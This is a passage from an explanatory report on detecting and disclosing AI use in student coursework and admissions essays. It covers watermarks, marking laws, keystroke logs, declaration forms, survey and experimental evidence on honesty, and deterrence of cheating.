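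Lightly edited text would score between human-written and fully AI-written text. If Claude changed 240 words of a 1,200-word essay, that would be about 320 of its 1,600 tokens. If a green-list scheme made 65% of those 320 tokens green, the essay would have 848 green tokens, 48 more than the 800 expected by chance, and z would be 48 ÷ 20 = 2.4. A detector with a 1% false positive rate, which flags anything above about 2.3, would flag this essay roughly half the time. A detector with a threshold of 4 would rarely flag it. Grammar corrections alone would usually change too few words to register, as Anthropic says of proofreading.

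*ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026) reports a similar limit for textGrain, which cannot show how much a person contributed. This limit would matter most for non-native writers. OpenAI held back an earlier watermark partly because it might unfairly affect them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024). A watermark on their essays would correctly indicate AI use, but an instructor could easily mistake it for proof that AI had drafted the text.

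### Marking duties in law

Providers began marking text in 2026 mainly because the EU required it. Article 50(2) of its AI Act obliges providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems launched on or after August 2, 2026 had to comply from that date, and systems already on the market had until December 2. Providers do not have to mark content that was in circulation before August 2, though according to the law firm Cobalt, the European Commission recommends it where technically feasible.

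A voluntary code of practice accepts watermarking as one way to comply and commits its signatories to providing detection systems. About 190 organizations have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Article 50 places few duties on people who use AI-generated text. According to the compliance site ComplianceHub.Wiki, publishers must disclose such text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and holds editorial responsibility. The news industry body IPTC (2026) notes that the Act also exempts personal, non-professional use. A student who hands in an unlabeled AI essay may break the university's rules but is unlikely to break this law.

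The EU AI Act's marking duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing. Stan (2026) observes in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's watermark can still flag proofread text, while a publisher can print a fully AI-written article without a label. An instructor should therefore not assume that a legally required mark appears only on text the law regards as AI-generated.

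California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free tool that detects the disclosures, but it does not cover text. An amendment moved its start date to August 2, 2026.

### What a missing mark means

Finding a watermark can be strong evidence that a particular model produced some of the wording, but not finding one is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. The student may have used an open-weight model, an older model or ChatGPT outside the EU, or paraphrased the output. The passage may also be too short for a watermark to be detected.

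In the example class, 10 of the 100 essays were AI-written. Suppose four of those came from unmarked models, three lost their mark in rewriting, and the detector finds the other three. With a strict threshold, those three flags are almost certainly right. But seven of the 97 unflagged essays are AI-written, so an unflagged essay still has about a 7% chance of being AI-written, down from 10% before the test.

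An honest student gains almost nothing from a test that finds no mark. If a panel already suspects the student on other grounds, the student still needs drafts or notes to support their account. Wider marking would help somewhat, but students who want to cheat can use any good model that remains unmarked.

### Signed metadata

A provider can also attach a record to the text. C2PA, an industry standard used by camera makers and photo-editing companies, defines such a record, called a manifest. It can list the software that made a file and any later edits. The signer adds a digital signature and a hash, a short code calculated from the content. If anyone changes the content, its hash no longer matches the recorded one, which reveals the change.

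Forging a signature would require the signer's secret key, and the manifest can describe each edit in more detail than a watermark can. But people can remove the manifest. OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing content provenance* that metadata can disappear when people upload a file, convert it or take a screenshot, and has added watermarks to its images for that reason.

Plain text has no obvious place for a manifest, but version 2.4 of the C2PA specification covers this case. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* converts the manifest into invisible characters, which are meant to stay with the text when it is copied and pasted. There are 256 of these characters, one for each possible value of a byte, so a 5,000-byte manifest would add 5,000 invisible characters to an essay with about 7,000 visible ones.

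*Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) raises the scheme as a topic for the committee that maintains Unicode, the standard for encoding characters. Retyping the text deletes the manifest, as does pasting it into a program that removes unusual characters. If the student pastes the text intact and then corrects one word, the signature remains but the hash no longer matches the essay.

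C2PA's guidance allows a provider to store the manifest in an outside repository, but matching an essay to its manifest is difficult once the wording has changed. Anthropic attaches signed credentials to image files that Claude creates and relies on watermarks for text. For essays, signed metadata is most useful to writers who want to keep it, such as an author who sends a journal a file with its editing history intact.

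### Providers' logs

A provider that keeps its model's output can check whether an essay appears in it. The provider splits each answer into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so a paraphrase gets numbers similar to the original's. When an institution submits an essay, the provider converts it the same way, finds the closest stored passages, and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold.

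In 2023, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tested a search of 15 million stored AI outputs. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, it found 80% to 97% of AI passages that another model had paraphrased. The main advantage of logs is that they can still identify paraphrased text, since paraphrasing most often defeats watermarks. But a popular chatbot produces far more than 15 million answers, and a larger database holds more near-matches to any human text, particularly when a whole class has answered the same question.

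A provider could also use its log to measure how much AI contributed. If it stored what the student typed as well as the answer, it could calculate Shan and colleagues' edit ratio. A log of answers alone would be misleading. When a student asks a chatbot to fix the commas in an essay, the answer is nearly the student's own text, so the submitted essay would match the log almost perfectly even though AI contributed little.

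Users would lose privacy because the provider would have to keep everyone's conversations, including those that users want to delete, to catch a few students. Searches could also expose people who are not students, since anyone with access could submit a colleague's resignation letter or a partner's apology to find out whether a chatbot had written it. Storing only the lists of numbers would reduce the damage from a leak, but then nobody could compare the two versions word by word.

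A student can volunteer the relevant part of a log by exporting the conversation, so the instructor can see exactly what the student asked for and received. But the student chooses which conversations to export, and one provider's logs don't cover another provider's chatbot or a model running on a laptop.

### Process records

Version histories and keystroke logs record how a text was written, so they do not depend on which model a student might have used. A keystroke log is more detailed than a version history and records each key press, deletion and pause. Products such as Grammarly Authorship turn this information into a report that separates text the writer typed from text they pasted or generated with AI.

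Saved drafts are the best available evidence of how much AI contributed to a paper. For example, the "pre-AI" checkpoint that NeurIPS asked for lets a reader compare a paper before and after AI edits. A draft from three weeks before the deadline, with half the argument missing and different examples, is much more informative than any detector score.

Retyping is the obvious way to defeat keystroke logs. At 40 words a minute, a student can copy a 1,200-word chatbot essay in half an hour, and the log will show steady typing with nothing pasted. Students composing their own essays usually type less steadily, because they stop, go back and delete sentences. Scott Crossley and colleagues reported in 2024 that a program trained on keystroke logs could distinguish composed essays from transcribed ones with 99% accuracy.

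That result shows that careless copying leaves traces. It is weaker evidence about students who know that someone will examine the log, since they can pause, reorder paragraphs and make deliberate mistakes. Some browser extensions will type a text into a document at human speed, with pauses and typos. A keystroke log makes cheating harder but can't rule it out. A student who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and rephrases each sentence while typing may leave a record much like an honest writer's.

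Honest students can also have records that look suspicious. Some people draft on paper, dictate, or write in one application and paste the result into another. A student who works out an essay in their first language and then types the English version will leave a record much like that of someone copying a text. These false alarms would depend on a person's working habits instead of their vocabulary, but they could still fall repeatedly on the same students, as a detector's errors do.

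Keystroke logs are also intrusive. They record the sentences the writer deleted, the hours they worked and how often they stopped. A student who keeps a version history and shows it only if accused reveals much less than one whose instructor receives the full log of every assignment. But full logs give the instructor better evidence, because the student cannot decide afterward which records exist.

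### Supervised writing and oral questions

An instructor who watches students write does not need a watermark or a log to know who wrote the work. Supervision works regardless of the AI model or the writer's style, and paraphrasing does not affect it. But no department can supervise the weeks of reading and revision behind a long essay.

A partial check is more feasible. Students could spend 40 minutes in class writing a passage that develops an argument from their essay, with a copy of the essay in front of them. The instructor would check whether the student can extend the argument or answer an objection to it. Comparing the prose of the two pieces would be less useful, because people write worse under time pressure and a student may have had permitted help with the essay's grammar.

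Oral questioning tests the same thing more directly. The best questions are about the writing, such as why the student chose a particular source, what they cut, or which paragraph they found hardest to write. General questions about the subject can fail to test this, as they did in the viva that the OIA criticized.

Examiners make mistakes too. A student who has studied a chatbot's essay carefully may explain it well, while an honest student may freeze or struggle to speak a language they write competently. If 5% of honest authors and 60% of students who submitted AI-written work answer badly, a bad answer multiplies the odds of AI writing by 12. When 10% of essays are AI-written, that raises the chance from 10% to only 57%. A bad answer together with a strong watermark in the essay would be much stronger evidence.

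Staff time limits how widely a department can use such conversations. Ten minutes with each of 100 students takes almost 17 hours, not counting preparation or notes. If the conversation counts toward the grade, some of that time replaces marking. The instructor then assesses what the student can explain, and a student who had a chatbot write the essay still has to learn the material well enough to defend it.

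## Whether writers declare AI use when asked

Version histories and oral questions take staff time, so many institutions ask writers to declare their AI use. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 55 policy documents, nearly half of them British, and classed 17 as relying mainly on declarations. Another 20 combined several approaches, and only two relied mainly on detecting and punishing AI use. Yet many writers leave the declaration blank or sign one that appears to be untrue.

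### A compulsory form at King's Business School

Around 2023, King's Business School at King's College London put a compulsory AI declaration on its coursework cover sheet. Students had to state either that they had used no AI or where it had helped them. KCLSU, the students' union, told them that this was "not a trick question" and that the examiner only wanted to know whether and how they had used AI. Declaring AI use was therefore not supposed to disadvantage students who had followed the rules.

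Chahna Gonsalves, who teaches marketing at the school, studied how students responded to the declaration. *Structuring Transparency* (Micallef and Petrovska, 2026) reports that she found 74% of students failed to complete it. Kohli, who interviewed Gonsalves for a higher education magazine, writes in *Disclosure or Disarray?* that the figure was 74% of the students who had used AI.

Suppose 60 of 100 students used AI. If 74% of those users didn't declare it, about 44 students used AI without saying so. But if 74 of all 100 students left the declaration blank, up to 40 of them may have had nothing to declare, and the number of undeclared users could be between 34 and 60. The second reading, Micallef and Petrovska's, is more plausible because a school can count blank forms but cannot easily tell who used AI. The 74% would then be the share of incomplete forms, and only a rough guide to how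 many students hid their AI use.

Gonsalves also interviewed students, who said they did not declare AI use because of fear of academic consequences, ambiguous guidelines, inconsistent enforcement and the influence of other students. They felt that completing the declaration was like admitting to plagiarism.

Other courses have had higher completion rates. In a case study from the University of Cape Town, every student on one course filled in a declaration when submitting work, and the convenor thought only a handful had been dishonest. But full completion doesn't show that the answers were true, and a convenor can notice only the declarations that clash with the work.

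A teacher at the London School of Economics asked students in a course twice whether they had used AI, which gives a better idea of how many first answers are wrong. *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses* (Hoang, Schulte and Horozoglu, 2025) reports that 37 of 219 responses (17%) declared AI use in the first round. In the second round, 55 of the 182 students who had answered no changed their answer to yes, which raised the total to 42%. Of the 92 students who eventually declared AI use, 60% had denied it at first.

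Some of those 55 may have concealed their use and then changed their minds. Others may have misunderstood the question. Grammarly was one of the two most popular tools in the course, and checking grammar was among the most common uses, so a student could have answered no because they didn't think of Grammarly as AI. The report does not describe what the teacher told students between the two rounds, which might have distinguished the two explanations.

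### Signed statements in university admissions

Applicants to a selective program have stronger reasons to conceal AI use than students who are allowed to use it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* covers 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Before submitting, applicants signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation. From the 2023 admissions cycle, the statement also ruled out generative AI.

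In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay, out of five, that GPTZero classed as AI-written with high confidence. That share had risen by about 20 percentage points a year since 2023. False positives can explain little of this, since GPTZero flagged under 1% of applicants before ChatGPT.

The 56% probably understates how many applicants broke the rule, because it leaves out essays that GPTZero labeled "mixed" even though the program banned any AI use. But it counts an applicant with one flagged essay the same as an applicant with five. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, applicants who submitted AI-written essays averaged 2.32 each. If that also held in 2025, about 26% of all essays were AI-written.

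The study cannot show whether the signed statement deterred anyone, because every applicant had to sign it. The program also gave the statement little support, since staff did not check for violations and applicants signed just before submission, when they had normally finished writing. The statement let applicants deny AI use but not report a limited use, such as help with a translation. An applicant who had used AI could only sign falsely, rewrite the essay or abandon the application.

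Applicants who signed falsely may still have hurt their chances of admission. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a drop of 7.7 percentage points in those chances. Much of this gap reflected other differences between applicants. After the researchers adjusted for about 400 measures, including test scores and work experience, the drop was 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for the average applicant who used AI.

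AI-written essays were also better on average, which hides part of the penalty. When the researchers compared essays of similar quality, the estimated loss rose to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for the average AI user. That estimate is harder to interpret because AI use changes an essay's quality. Unmeasured differences between applicants could also explain part of either estimate. The 1.5-point loss was not statistically significant in 2023 alone. The researchers left out the 2025 decisions because the program had overhauled its admissions process after seeing their results.

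Their experiment with admissions officers suggests that the officers gave some essays lower marks partly because they suspected AI use. The penalty persisted after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the essay and for whether GPTZero had flagged it. The study does not show what would have happened to an applicant who admitted using AI, but admitting it would have meant confessing to breaking the rules.

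### Why surveys give lower figures

Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 6,000 students at seven UK universities, led from Edinburgh Napier University. Of all respondents, 32% said they did not use AI for their studies. Among those who did, 67% said they would not use it for any part of an assessment if told not to, and another 5.2% admitted to using it "most of the time" or "always" when they knew it was forbidden.

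If a third of the AI users could not say they would obey a ban, they make up about 22% of all students surveyed, well below the 56% of applicants whose essays GPTZero flagged.

Some of the difference arises because the UK students were answering about their courses in general, while the applicants were competing for places and many were writing in a second language. Applicants also counted toward the 56% if just one of their five essays was flagged.

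People may also classify their own writing differently than a detector does. GPTZero's "AI-written" category includes text that a person drafted and a model rewrote. An applicant who had a chatbot rewrite a draft could believe the essay was their own work, and a student who did the same with coursework might report in a survey that they had followed the rules.

The 67% figure also measures what students expect they would do. Duke students' stated intentions about reporting classmates were a poor guide to their behavior. Students who use AI against the rules may also be less willing to take a survey about it, or to answer truthfully if they do.

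Students answer even harmless questions inconsistently. Another survey, of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, found that 94% used AI in at least one way, according to the British radio station LBC, but 32% of the Edinburgh Napier sample said they didn't use it for their studies. In the survey LBC reports, 12% said they had included AI-generated text in assessed work, up from 8% in 2025. However, HEPI (2025), a higher education think tank, put the 2025 share at 18%, perhaps because one of the figures counts text that students edited first.

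Applicants' self-reports are low too. The admissions study cites a survey in which 30% of college applicants said they had used AI to help with their personal essays. A fifth of those, or 6% of all applicants, said they had used it to produce a final draft. Most of the surveyed applicants were applying to different programs from the one in the study, but that alone can't explain the gap between 6% and 56%. The text analysis is the better guide to how often applicants break a ban, because the detector rarely flags essays written before ChatGPT, and there is no similar check on the surveys. Surveys and interviews are more useful for finding out why writers don't disclose AI use.

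### Which writers declare

A declaration form can mislead instructors even when many students fill it in. *Structuring Transparency* describes research on cybersecurity students in the UK who mostly declared surface-level uses of AI, such as editing and proofreading. They may have used AI mainly for those tasks, or the heavier users may not have said so.

*Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (2026) found that 46.1% of students surveyed supported compulsory declarations, 18.9% opposed them and 35% were neutral. According to the paper, students who use AI in permitted ways are more likely to declare it than those who misuse it. Suppose 40 students in a class have AI proofread their essays and 20 have it draft them, and 30 of the first group but two of the second declare this. Only two of the 32 declarations would mention drafting, so the instructor might conclude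 that about 6% of AI users had it write their essays, when the true share was a third.

Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning*, a report from a British higher education policy site, argues that declarations may make matters worse. According to its summary, they penalize honest students "while catching none of the heavy users". The report draws on a survey of 1,055 students at 52 institutions and on focus groups with student representatives in February and March 2026.

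That claim is too strong, because students' accounts cannot show every heavy user or whether any of them got caught. But the worry is reasonable. In the example class, an instructor who marked down every declared use would penalize 30 students for proofreading and only two for drafting, while the other 18 students who had AI draft their essays would lose nothing. Students who heard about this would have a reason not to declare next time.

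### What declaring costs the writer

Disclosing AI use can make people trust the writer less, whether or not the use broke a rule. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers and investors. People and organizations that disclosed AI use were consistently trusted less than those that did not disclose it.

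University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Glessmer (2025), in a blog post about the experiments, reports that students also trusted the professor less than one who had given the grading to a teaching assistant. The students were therefore objecting to more than the professor's delegating the work.

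Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, the sense that a person is doing the job in the accepted way. People still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so disclosing AI use draws attention to a departure from that norm. Trust fell less among people who liked technology, but it still fell. It also fell when disclosure was compulsory, as it is on most university forms.

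Other experiments suggest that how much disclosing AI use hurts a writer depends on the text and its readers. Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, collected 990 evaluations from 261 people across six kinds of writing. Disclosure generally made the author seem less trustworthy, competent and likable, most of all in personal messages, and readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant. In another experiment, *LLM or Human?* (2026), disclosure did not change people's trust in the quality of the text, but they saw the writer as less qualified and as having made less effort. That could hurt a student even if the instructor thinks the essay is good.

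Detailed disclosures may reduce trust more than brief ones. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and only the detailed version lowered their trust. The sample is small and markers may react differently from news readers, but the finding is relevant because universities often ask for detailed declarations.

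Disclosure can also reassure readers who already suspect AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study of research abstracts in which readers who saw no disclosure speculated about where the text came from, while a disclosure ended the speculation and raised trust. Readers rated abstracts written by people and edited by a model as the clearest. As readers come to suspect AI in everything, writers who used it lightly may gain less by not saying so.

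Schilke and Reimann found that trust in AI users fell further when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, found a similar pattern in an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages. Disclosure at the start made the message less credible, and readers retained 17% less information, but the institution kept its credibility. When readers learned of the AI use only afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially. Readers did not suspect AI in well-written messages until someone told them.

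A writer who thought only about reputation would therefore weigh the small, certain harm of declaring against the larger, uncertain harm of being exposed. If exposure did twice as much harm as declaring, silence would be the better choice whenever the chance of exposure was below one half. Markers in the University of Reading test flagged about 6% of the AI-written submissions. At that rate, exposure would have to do more than 16 times as much harm as declaring before declaring became the better choice. Many writers will declare anyway because they want to be honest, but the form gives them no other incentive.

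### Fear of a penalty

Some students don't declare AI use because they know they have broken a rule. Better wording on the form will not persuade them, since an honest answer would be evidence against them. Gonsalves told Kohli that students have "no compelling incentive to be truthful" and that universities have no real way to verify what they declare.

Students who have followed the rules can be afraid too. In the survey reported by LBC, 42% of undergraduates said that fear of being accused of cheating put them off using AI. Roar, the student newspaper at King's, found that the university had expelled ten students since September 2022 in cases where AI misuse was a major reason. The misconduct committee had considered 55 cases that mentioned AI, and 42 of those students faced some disciplinary action. These were cases of misuse, but that may not reassure a student who isn't sure whether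 a particular use was allowed.

Penalties can be unofficial. Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘marking students down’ when they suspect AI use* describes staff giving lower marks to work they only suspect involved AI. A student who expects this may think that declaring AI use will prompt markers to look for faults.

A university could promise not to punish anyone for what they declare. Jeannie Marie Paterson, who directs a center for AI and digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, told Kohli that a declaration should not be the only basis for a penalty, because that would give an advantage to dishonest students who declare nothing. Times Higher Education's *‘Don’t be sorry, just declare it’* reports that the 214 students in two runs of one course responded well to a similar approach. But a promise covering every use would also protect a student who declared that a chatbot had written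 the whole essay. Protecting only permitted uses avoids that problem but requires students to know which uses are permitted.

### Unclear rules

Students often don't know what they have to declare. Gill-Simmen and Shüler (2025) give students a table of typical cases. According to the table, students must declare using AI to polish grammar, but not using it to review a draft for clarity, provided they use it "like Grammarly". If they ask AI about the flow of paragraphs, they must declare it only if they copy the suggested structure. The table is clearer than most rules, but a student who accepts half a dozen suggestions on one draft could easily misclassify them.

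Rules also differ between courses. HKU Common Core's *False Positives and Real Anxiety* describes interviews with 58 students and 12 teachers, which found that one class banned Grammarly while AI-generated essays went undetected in another. King's College London tells students that they do not normally need to disclose every use of AI, but that some assessments or programs require them to. A student taking four courses may have to follow four different disclosure rules, and will sometimes declare too little by mistake.

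The Wonkhe report adds that students often use AI in several ways on one assignment, such as searching for sources and then speeding up the writing. A checkbox for whether a student used AI does not distinguish between these uses. Micallef and Petrovska propose a longer form for written work, with six categories such as planning, generating text and revising. For each category, students state whether they used AI and whether their use was minor, moderate or extensive, and give examples of their prompts.

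Micallef and Petrovska's disclosure form would help an honest student answer accurately and let the instructor tell proofreading from ghostwriting, but they have not yet tested whether students answer it more honestly. They also acknowledge that students can misjudge how much of the work was AI's. If detailed disclosures reduce trust more than brief ones, as Prajod found with news readers, some students might be less willing to fill in a more informative form.

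### AI use that seems too routine to declare

Many writers think of AI as an ordinary tool, and those who use it in most of their writing may not remember each use, just as they wouldn't remember which words a spellchecker fixed. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* cites a survey of 777 researchers that links nondisclosure to how normal AI use has become and to researchers' own judgment that their use was appropriate. People who don't disclose for these reasons believe they have nothing to report and aren't necessarily afraid or confused.

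Participants in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) judged the need for disclosure partly by whether the writer could still claim the work as their own. One thought disclosure was necessary because of how much the AI had helped, while another thought the extent of AI use made it unnecessary. Readers may use a different standard. One participant, asked about a student's personal statement, thought an admissions officer should know whether the applicant could spell and structure a sentence without help.

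The same difficulty makes it hard to measure how many journal authors fail to declare AI use. Comparing the share of articles that carry a declaration with the share that a detector flags may not be enough, because some flagged authors may have used AI only to improve their English, which the STM Association's 2023 guidelines did not require them to disclose. An editor at a journal that follows those guidelines would also need to know how each author used AI.

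## Whether trust or surveillance produces honest reports

A writer who has used AI can report it on the declaration form or leave it out. An institution can encourage reporting by making it less burdensome or by making omission riskier. Researchers have tested both approaches on exams, games and paid online tasks but hardly ever on AI declarations, so most of the evidence comes from related kinds of dishonesty.

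### A model of the choice

Call the cost of declaring d. It might be a lower mark or a more suspicious reader. A writer who hides the AI use avoids d but runs a risk: with probability q, the institution establishes the hidden use and imposes a sanction, S. Most people also dislike lying, and m stands for that discomfort. A writer who weighs these costs declares when:

d < qS + m

Suppose the writer counts everything in marks, and the sanction for hidden use is 50.

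| Cost of declaring (d) | Chance of being caught (q) | Expected sanction (qS) | Who declares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 2 | Writers with m above 3 |
| 5 | 20% | 10 | Everyone |
| 0 | 4% | 2 | Everyone |

The lower value of q is realistic, judging by how few AI-written submissions the markers flagged in the University of Reading test.

Raising q to 20% or cutting d to 0 leads every writer to declare. Cutting d needs no investigators, but markers have to stop taking marks off for declared use. Raising q needs a check that catches hidden use five times as often, and if the check makes mistakes, it also flags writers with nothing to hide.

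The policies also differ in how much AI people use. Someone who uses AI will declare it or hide it depending on which brings the smaller expected loss, d or qS + m. Take a writer with no scruples (m = 0) for whom a chatbot's help is worth 4 marks. With d = 5 and q = 20%, the smaller loss is 5, so the writer does without AI. With d = 5 and q = 4%, the expected loss from hiding is only 2, so the writer uses AI and hides it. With d = 0, the writer uses AI and declares it. A school that only wants to know how its students work can therefore set d to zero, but a school that wants them to write without AI can't do that for the uses it forbids.

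Under an outright ban, d can be as large as S, because a writer who truthfully declares AI use admits to breaking the rule. With both at 50 and q at 20%, only a writer with m above 40 would declare. A postgraduate in Wonkhe's focus groups, whose university asked students to sign that they had not used AI, said "it seems you guys want us to lie to you". *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes the same problem at journals that forbid peer reviewers to use AI. A reviewer who used it cannot acknowledge it without admitting a violation, and one who didn't use it cannot prove that. The paper proposes a graded statement that separates language checking from heavier uses, and argues that researchers who use AI openly and produce strong work should face no penalty.

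*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) presents a fuller model for online platforms, whose creators can avoid AI, disclose using it, or hide it. As AI becomes more valuable, open use gives way to a mixture of disclosure and concealment, and eventually nobody creates without AI. In part of the model, penalties for hidden use do more harm than good because they lower the value of AI content that the platform wants to keep. Universities have no such interest in the AI content of essays, so that result doesn't carry over to coursework. But the model suggests that a penalty that worked when AI was a minor convenience may stop working once AI saves a student a week of work.

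### The chance of being caught

In the simple model, doubling the chance of being caught (q) has the same effect as doubling the sanction (S). Real people seem to respond more to q. *Can Theory-Informed Message Framing Drive Honest and Motivated Performance* (Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues, 2026) cites research on cheating in which the perceived likelihood of being caught often had more influence than the severity of the punishment. Severity also has practical limits. With q at 4%, a writer with m = 0 who would lose 5 marks by declaring would do so only if the sanction exceeded 125 marks. Harsh penalties can also lower q, because people hesitate to start a case that may end in expulsion, as some Princeton witnesses did in the 1970s.

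*Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates* reports a randomized experiment in which telling students that their instructors could detect plagiarism had little effect on cheating. Telling students that they had been caught and were on a watch list cut their later attempts by at least 65%. Students probably discount detection methods they have never seen anyone use, so announcing a check does not necessarily make people expect to be caught.

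Plagiarism software has worked better where penalties came with it. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) cites a study of medical students in which plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% across successive cohorts after their school introduced the software with penalties. In another study at the University of Botswana, a warning about Turnitin lowered plagiarism from 20.5% to 16.2%. Those students knew what to avoid because the software detects copied text, whereas students told that their essay will go through an AI detector don't know what triggers one.

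Tabach's experiment comes closest to a direct test of whether the threat of AI detection changes behavior. Twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces on remote work with a chatbot available. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyze their submission and that the researcher would record the score. The notice made little difference. On a scale where 1 means the submission copies one of the chatbot's answers word for word, the warned writers averaged 0.953 and the others 0.978. Judges who compared pairs of texts picked the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time, though none of the measured features of the writing explained why.

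A study of 21 people recruited from the researcher's friends and contacts could easily miss a moderate effect. A high score also had no consequences for the participants, so S was zero in the model. The notice therefore gave them no reason to change their choices, even if it raised q.

Supervision has a much clearer effect on behavior. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares the time students spent on math word problems, which are easy to hand to a chatbot, and graph problems, which are harder to hand over. In unsupervised assessments after ChatGPT's release, students became steadily faster at word problems, by a total of 11.6% relative to graph problems. In proctored assessments, the difference between the two stayed the same. The two trends had run in parallel before the release, so AI is the most likely explanation. Proctoring seems to have stopped the AI use, but the study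 doesn't measure how truthfully students report unsupervised use.

### An honor code against a warning

Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments*, compared an appeal to honor with a threat. They randomly divided students taking two online final exams for a free algorithms course in India into three groups. One group got no extra message, another typed out an honor code promising not to visit other websites or get help, and the third typed out a warning that listed consequences for cheating, such as suspension of their course account.

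The team measured cheating directly instead of asking about it. They looked for copied answers and posted the exam questions on their own website, which was the top search result for the exact wording. They then repeated the design on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers in India and the United States could earn a bonus by visiting a site they had been told not to visit. The table shows the percentage of each group that cheated. The honor code rates in the last three rows are calculated from the paper's counts of cheaters.

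| Test | No message | Honor code | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, August 2014 (404 students) | 34 | 25 | 15 |
| Exam, February 2015 (199 students) | 26 | 26 | 13 |
| Mechanical Turk, India (394 workers) | 42 | 36 | 18 |
| Mechanical Turk, US (1,730 workers) | 19 | 15 | 10 |

The warning roughly halved cheating in all four tests, although the result for the smaller exam fell just short of statistical significance. The honor code never had a significant effect, but it may still have had some effect. In the first exam, where each group had fewer than 150 people, it lowered cheating by 9 points, about as much as the best oath did in the far larger tax experiment. The difference between the honor code and the warning in that exam was also not significant after correction for multiple tests.

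At the end of the Mechanical Turk task, the researchers asked workers whether they had visited the forbidden site, supposedly to filter out biased answers. In India, 38.0% of the cheaters who had seen no message admitted it, compared with 10.5% of those who had typed out the honor code. In the United States, the figures were 19.6% and 6.6%, a difference that was not quite significant. The warning had no significant effect on how many cheaters admitted visiting the site.

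Out of every 100 Indian workers who saw no message, about 16 cheated and admitted it, and 26 cheated and hid it. Out of every 100 who saw the honor code, about 4 admitted cheating and 32 hid it. Among American workers, about 4 admitted cheating and 15 hid it without a message, compared with 1 and 14 with the honor code. The honor code did not clearly reduce hidden cheating in either country. It may have deterred mostly people who would have confessed anyway. It may also have made confessing more embarrassing, since cheaters would have to admit to breaking their word too. In the model, a pledge would raise both m and d, and the two effects could cancel out.

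The warning probably reduced false reports, because far fewer people cheated and about the same share of cheaters confessed as before. If 38% of the warned Indian cheaters admitted it, only about 11 in every 100 workers would have cheated and hidden it.

These experiments predate chatbots, and the warning may have driven away some honest people who feared a false accusation. On Mechanical Turk, 13.6% of workers who saw it abandoned the task, compared with 7.4% of those who saw the honor code. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues also caution that people may stop taking warnings seriously if they see them often or if cheating is hard to detect, as it is with much AI writing. Not all later work agrees with their results. Mukherjee and colleagues interpret recent comparisons as showing that honor code reminders are often the most effective message, and they cite evidence that warnings work especially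 well when combined with one.

### The effect of control on honest people

The case for trust rests partly on the idea that checking people makes them behave worse. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in a 2006 experiment. One player, the agent, chose how much to give up for the benefit of another, the principal. The principal could impose a minimum contribution or leave the choice free. On average, agents contributed less when the principal imposed a minimum than when they were left free to choose, and Falk and Kosfeld attributed this to agents feeling mistrusted.

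Later experiments suggest that this hidden cost of control is real but easy to avoid. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and two colleagues repeated the experiment four times and usually found costs too small to cancel the benefit of control. In 2012, Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found that a minimum often does no harm when both sides have agreed to it, and in another experiment the cost disappeared when the minimum bound both players. These results would favor a class that discusses and agrees on its AI rules over one whose instructor just announces a detector. But contributing points in a game is different from telling the truth on a form, and none of these experiments measured lying.

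Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether a gentler approach reduces cheating. They gave 1,232 people an unsupervised word puzzle with rewards for correct answers. Some saw one of 45 short supportive messages, such as encouragement to choose their own approach or a reminder of past successes. Among people who saw a message, 19% cheated on every item and 63% never cheated, compared with 33% and 53% among those who saw none. The share who cheated on only some items was slightly higher with a message (18% versus 14%), presumably because some people who would have cheated throughout did so only part of the time. The messages did not hurt performance.

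Messages built on quite different psychological theories had almost identical effects, so it is unclear why they worked. Perhaps any message reminds people that somebody cares how they do the task. The experiment didn't test threats, so it can't show whether encouragement works better than surveillance. Mukherjee and colleagues avoided mentioning cheating because earlier research found that messages about misconduct can make honest test-takers feel accused.

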